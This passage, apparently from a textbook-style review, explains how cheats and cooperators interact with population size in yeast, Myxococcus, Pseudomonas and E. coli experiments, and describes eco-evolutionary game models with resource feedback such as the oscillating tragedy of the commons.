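| Change in daily dilution | Pure cooperator populations that survived | Mixed populations that survived |
|---|---|---|
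| From 667-fold to 32,000-fold, for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold, suddenly and for good | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold, in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The densities explain the first result. The 32,000-fold dilution left about 370 cells in a pure culture and about 360 in a mixed one, but only about 31 of those 360 were cooperators. Sanchez and Gore tried ten strengths of shock and estimated that mixed populations could withstand shocks only about a fifth as strong as pure ones could.

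In the two-step treatment, the cultures spent ten days at a 1,333-fold dilution before the final increase. This gave the mixed populations time to settle at a new equilibrium, from which they could survive the second step. The mixed populations also all survived when the researchers raised the dilution more smoothly. The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between sudden and gradual change. If the speed of change had made no difference, all five deaths would have occurred in the sudden group less than 1 per cent of the time.

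### Why cooperators can gain ground in a dying population

In Sanchez and Gore's model, when the density of cooperators is above a threshold, sugar is plentiful and both types grow fast, but cheats grow faster. Below the threshold, both grow slowly, and cheats grow more slowly than cooperators. A population's density and its share of cooperators therefore together determine whether it recovers or dies out in the model. The 60 cultures showed the same pattern.

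Cooperators also gain share on the side of the boundary where the population collapses. Suppose a culture starts the day with 100 cooperators and 900 cheats, and that cooperators multiply 100-fold in a day and cheats only 50-fold. After a 667-fold dilution, about 15 cooperators and 67 cheats remain. After a second day of growth and the same dilution, there are about two cooperators and five cheats. The cooperators' share has risen from 10 to about 31 per cent, but the population has almost disappeared because even the cooperators multiply too slowly to replace the cells lost each day.

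The spread of cheats did not by itself destroy these populations. When a few cheats enter a full-sized population of cooperators, the population stays on the safe side of the boundary and moves to the mixed equilibrium, which is much closer to the boundary than where it started. Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution as a disturbance, but they expect temporary changes in temperature, acidity or sugar to have similar effects.

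### Bacteria whose cheats died out

In some bacteria, cheats can cause a crash without any outside shock. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some become hardy spores. They coordinate this with chemical signals. Cheats that do not make the signals produce few or no spores alone, but when mixed with cooperators they can use the cooperators' signals and produce more than their share of the spores.

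The web page *MyxoEE-2* describes an experiment from 2001 and 2002 that tested three genetically different cheats, each starting at 1 per cent of a population of cooperators. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer's 2003 paper, *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, reports that some cheats persisted alongside cooperators. Others became so common that the population crashed, after which the cheats died out and the cooperators survived. In some cases the whole population died out.

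These cheats produce more spores than cooperators when the cheats are rare, but fewer once they pass a certain frequency. The two should therefore coexist in a large population. After a crash, however, only a few spores may be left, and chance may largely determine whether they include cooperators, cheats or both.

In one case, a new mutation also changed the outcome by turning a cheat into a new kind of cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and the cheat it came from could not exploit it.

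A crash in a mixed population does not prove that cheating caused it. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, mixed every possible pair of nine *Myxococcus* strains from distant places. All nine could form spores well alone. In most pairs, the strains harmed each other and the mixture produced fewer spores. Some populations died out.

### A gene that keeps cheats from causing collapse

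*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live on the milk protein casein, but only if its cells release enzymes to digest it. Mutants without a working LasR, the protein that switches on this release, cheat by using other cells' enzymes. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* reports that in the standard laboratory strain, PAO1, cheats usually settle at 20 to 40 per cent of the population. One reason is that a second protein, RhlR, helps the bacteria produce cyanide, which limits the cheats. Without RhlR, cheats keep increasing until there are too few cooperators for the population to grow.

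PAO1 also has a damaged gene, *mexS*, which leaves a protein called MexT permanently active. To test whether this affects cheating, the researchers deleted the gene for MexT in some bacteria and repaired *mexS* in others. Either change stops MexT's constant activity. They then grew six cultures of each kind on casein for up to 30 days, along with six of another strain, PA14. For most of that time, they moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh casein every day.

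| Bacteria | Cultures that stopped growing | Median share of cheats on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| PAO1 | 1 of 6 | 6% |
| PAO1 without MexT | 4 of 6 | 6% |
| PAO1 with *mexS* repaired | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| PA14 | 5 of 6 | 94% |

The researchers suggest that PAO1 cooperators with a repaired *mexS* are easier to exploit because they release more of the shared products, which probably slows their own growth. In direct competition, cheats gained more against these cooperators than against ordinary PAO1, even though the repaired bacteria also produced about 30 times as much pyocyanin, a toxin that may deter cheats.

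This explanation does not fit all the results. The cultures without MexT failed much more often than cultures of ordinary PAO1, yet the median share of cheats on day 15 was the same. A LasR mutation that arose repeatedly in the bacteria without MexT may be part of the cause. When the researchers added this mutant to ordinary PAO1, it rose from 5 to about 75 per cent of the population in two days, while a cheat with no LasR made no significant gain. After the mutation appeared in the long experiment, the share of cells without the digestive enzymes fell quickly, but many of the cultures still died out. The researchers do not know how these mutants cooperate once they are in the majority.

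The numbers are also small. If deleting MexT had no effect, a gap as large as four failures to one would still arise about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for both changes to PAO1 taken together, since nine of those 12 cultures failed. If the changes had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 3 per cent of the time.

### When a collapse rescues cooperation

A falling population can also help cooperators. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* describes a public goods game in which low payoffs reduce the population's density. As density falls, the groups that share each public good shrink. A cooperator then gets back more of its own contribution, just as it does when loners refuse to play, so cooperation may become advantageous again.

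In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) looked at another effect of a population thinning out, which is that some small groups contain no cheats. In their simulations, cheats spread until the population collapsed. Some of the remaining groups happened to consist only of cooperators, and these grew well enough to restore the population. Cheats then spread again.

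To test this, the researchers engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli*. The cooperator released a molecule that switched on resistance to the antibiotic gentamicin in any cell that took it up. The cheat could use the molecule but did not make it. They distributed a mixture of the two among the wells of a plate, let the cells grow and release the molecule, and then added the antibiotic.

In the first round, every well received so many cells that all of them had much the same mixture. Populations with 20 per cent cooperators collapsed, and a stronger dose of antibiotic made the collapse worse. In the second round, the researchers distributed cells at the reduced densities. After the stronger dose, wells received so few cells that some contained only cooperators. These groups survived the antibiotic far better than groups of cheats. When the researchers pooled the wells, cooperators had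 typically increased their share and the population had recovered.

The number of cells per well strongly affects how often cooperators end up without cheats. Suppose 20 per cent of the cells are cooperators and each well gets a random sample. If a well receives one cell on average, about 8 per cent of wells contain cooperators and no cheats. If it receives ten on average, only about one well in 3,400 does. A collapse may therefore do little for cooperators unless it is severe enough to separate them from cheats.

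This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for the lasting cycle in the simulations, because it had only two rounds. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues followed the recovery directly in some populations and estimated it in others from the survival of pure groups. The collapse made the groups different from one another, but the experimenters supplied the wells and did the mixing, so a natural population would need some other way to split up and rejoin. Mutants that resist the antibiotic without the molecule can also rescue cheats, especially in large populations and at low doses.

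Severe reductions in numbers favour only some kinds of cooperation. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular myxobacterium*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reduced populations of *Myxococcus xanthus* to different degrees. The most severe treatment favoured growth and fruiting-body formation, but not the bacterium's other two cooperative traits, predation and spore germination.

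### When behaviour changes the game

A shortage of cooperators can endanger a population. Its members can also damage something they all depend on, such as a pasture, and so change the payoffs of the game they are playing. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called the overuse of such a resource the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) added the resource's effect on payoffs to the replicator equation.

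Let n be the state of the resource, from 0 when it is exhausted to 1 when it is full. In the simplest version of the model, individuals with a full resource play the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When the resource is exhausted, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting change places, so cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. In between, each payoff is a weighted average of its two extremes, and the cooperators' lead is

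(1 + x)(1 − 2n).

Cooperators are therefore ahead whenever the resource is less than half full. The resource changes at the rate

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource, relative to how fast defectors degrade it. If θ is 2, the resource recovers when more than a third of the population cooperates.

| Share of cooperators | Resource | Cooperators | Resource |
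|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third | More than half full | Decrease | Recovers |
| Less than a third | More than half full | Decrease | Declines |
| Less than a third | Less than half full | Increase | Declines |
| More than a third | Less than half full | Increase | Recovers |

A population goes through these four stages in order and then starts again. In this symmetrical version it repeats the same cycle forever. With other payoffs the cycles may grow or die away. Weitz and colleagues prove that they grow if

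(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀) > (S₀ − P₀)(T₁ − R₁),

where the subscript 1 stands for a full resource and 0 for an exhausted one. (This assumes that defecting always pays more with a full resource and cooperating always pays more with an exhausted one.)

Defectors have the lead when the resource is full, and cooperators have it when the resource is exhausted. The left-hand side is the product of these two leads when the favoured type is common, and the right-hand side is their product when it is rare. The cycles therefore die away if, on balance, the favoured type has a larger lead when it is rare. In one of the paper's examples, the left-hand side is 0.375 and the right-hand side is 0.125, so the cycles grow. In another, they are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population settles at one third cooperators with the resource about 40 per cent full.

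As the cycles grow, the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. In the equations, neither type ever disappears and the resource can always recover, but in a real population, a long period with almost no cooperators or almost no resource could easily end in extinction.

### Which populations can restore their resource?

Weitz and colleagues also analyzed other games in the exhausted state, still assuming that defection always has the higher payoff when the resource is full.

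| Game when the resource is exhausted | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Defecting always pays more | Defectors take over and the resource stays exhausted |
| The common type does better | Defectors take over and the resource stays exhausted |
| The rare type does better | Both types persist, and the resource may or may not recover |
| Cooperating always pays more | Cycles, or a steady mixture with a partly full resource |

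Once the resource is exhausted, it can recover only if a rare cooperator does better than the defectors around it. This means defection must not be an ESS in the damaged environment, even though it is one in the healthy environment.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose individuals play a snowdrift game when the resource is exhausted, and that θ is 2, so more than a third of them must cooperate for the resource to recover. In the earlier snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2.5, the population settles at 29 per cent cooperators, so cooperators persist but are too few to restore the resource. If c is 2 instead, half the population cooperates in the exhausted state and the resource begins to recover. Defecting becomes more rewarding as the resource recovers, and the share of cooperators falls from half to a third.

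The relative speed of the two processes does not affect the kind of outcome in Weitz's model, but it does in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, where the resource also changes on its own, as a fish stock does when it renews itself. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), each place has its own resource, and an equilibrium replaces the cycles if the resources change fast enough.

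*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared resource with reciprocity. Players cooperate with one probability after their partner cooperates and another after it defects, and both probabilities evolve in small steps. For example, if two players cooperate after 90 per cent of cooperative moves and 10 per cent of defections, they eventually cooperate half the time. If they forgive 30 per cent of defections, they cooperate three quarters of the time, which does more to restore the resource. Mandal and colleagues examine how rewards and punishments could prevent the tragedy even when defecting is the better choice with a full resource. They also find stable cycles, which a population returns to after a disturbance, whereas in Weitz's basic model a disturbed population stays on a new cycle.

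### How much of this have experiments tested?

Cycles can have other causes. Liu, Wild and West (2023), in *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, modelled populations in which cheats do better at high density because they are closer to cooperators they can exploit. This density effect alone led to a steady mixture of cheats and cooperators, and so did negative frequency dependence. Cycles appeared when the population also shrank at regular intervals, as it does when an experimenter dilutes a culture. Cooperators gained just after each dilution, and cheats gained as the population grew back. A researcher who sampled such a culture once a day, as Sanchez and Gore did, would see a steady mixture.

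When Liu and colleagues divided the population into small groups with limited mixing, chance differences between groups produced slower cycles of 10 to 20 rounds of growth. The model may explain why the share of cheats rises and falls in many laboratory cultures of viruses, and in natural populations of *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which shrink every winter. The model could also matter for medicine, because researchers are developing cheating viruses to suppress infections. If the share of cheats falls too low, they may die out and leave the harmful virus behind.

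The evidence that cheating and population size affect each other is fairly strong, at least in yeast. There is much less evidence for models in which behaviour changes the payoffs. Liu and colleagues list six earlier models that produce cycles. Three came with experiments, but Weitz's did not. The yeast spirals resemble Weitz's shrinking cycles, but Sanchez and Gore compared them with a model of population growth and did not measure payoffs in different environments.

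A direct test could measure how fast each type grows when rare, both when the resource is full and when it is exhausted. These four measurements would give all the differences needed to evaluate the condition for growing cycles. Researchers could then predict whether the cycles will grow or die away, and follow the population to see which happens.
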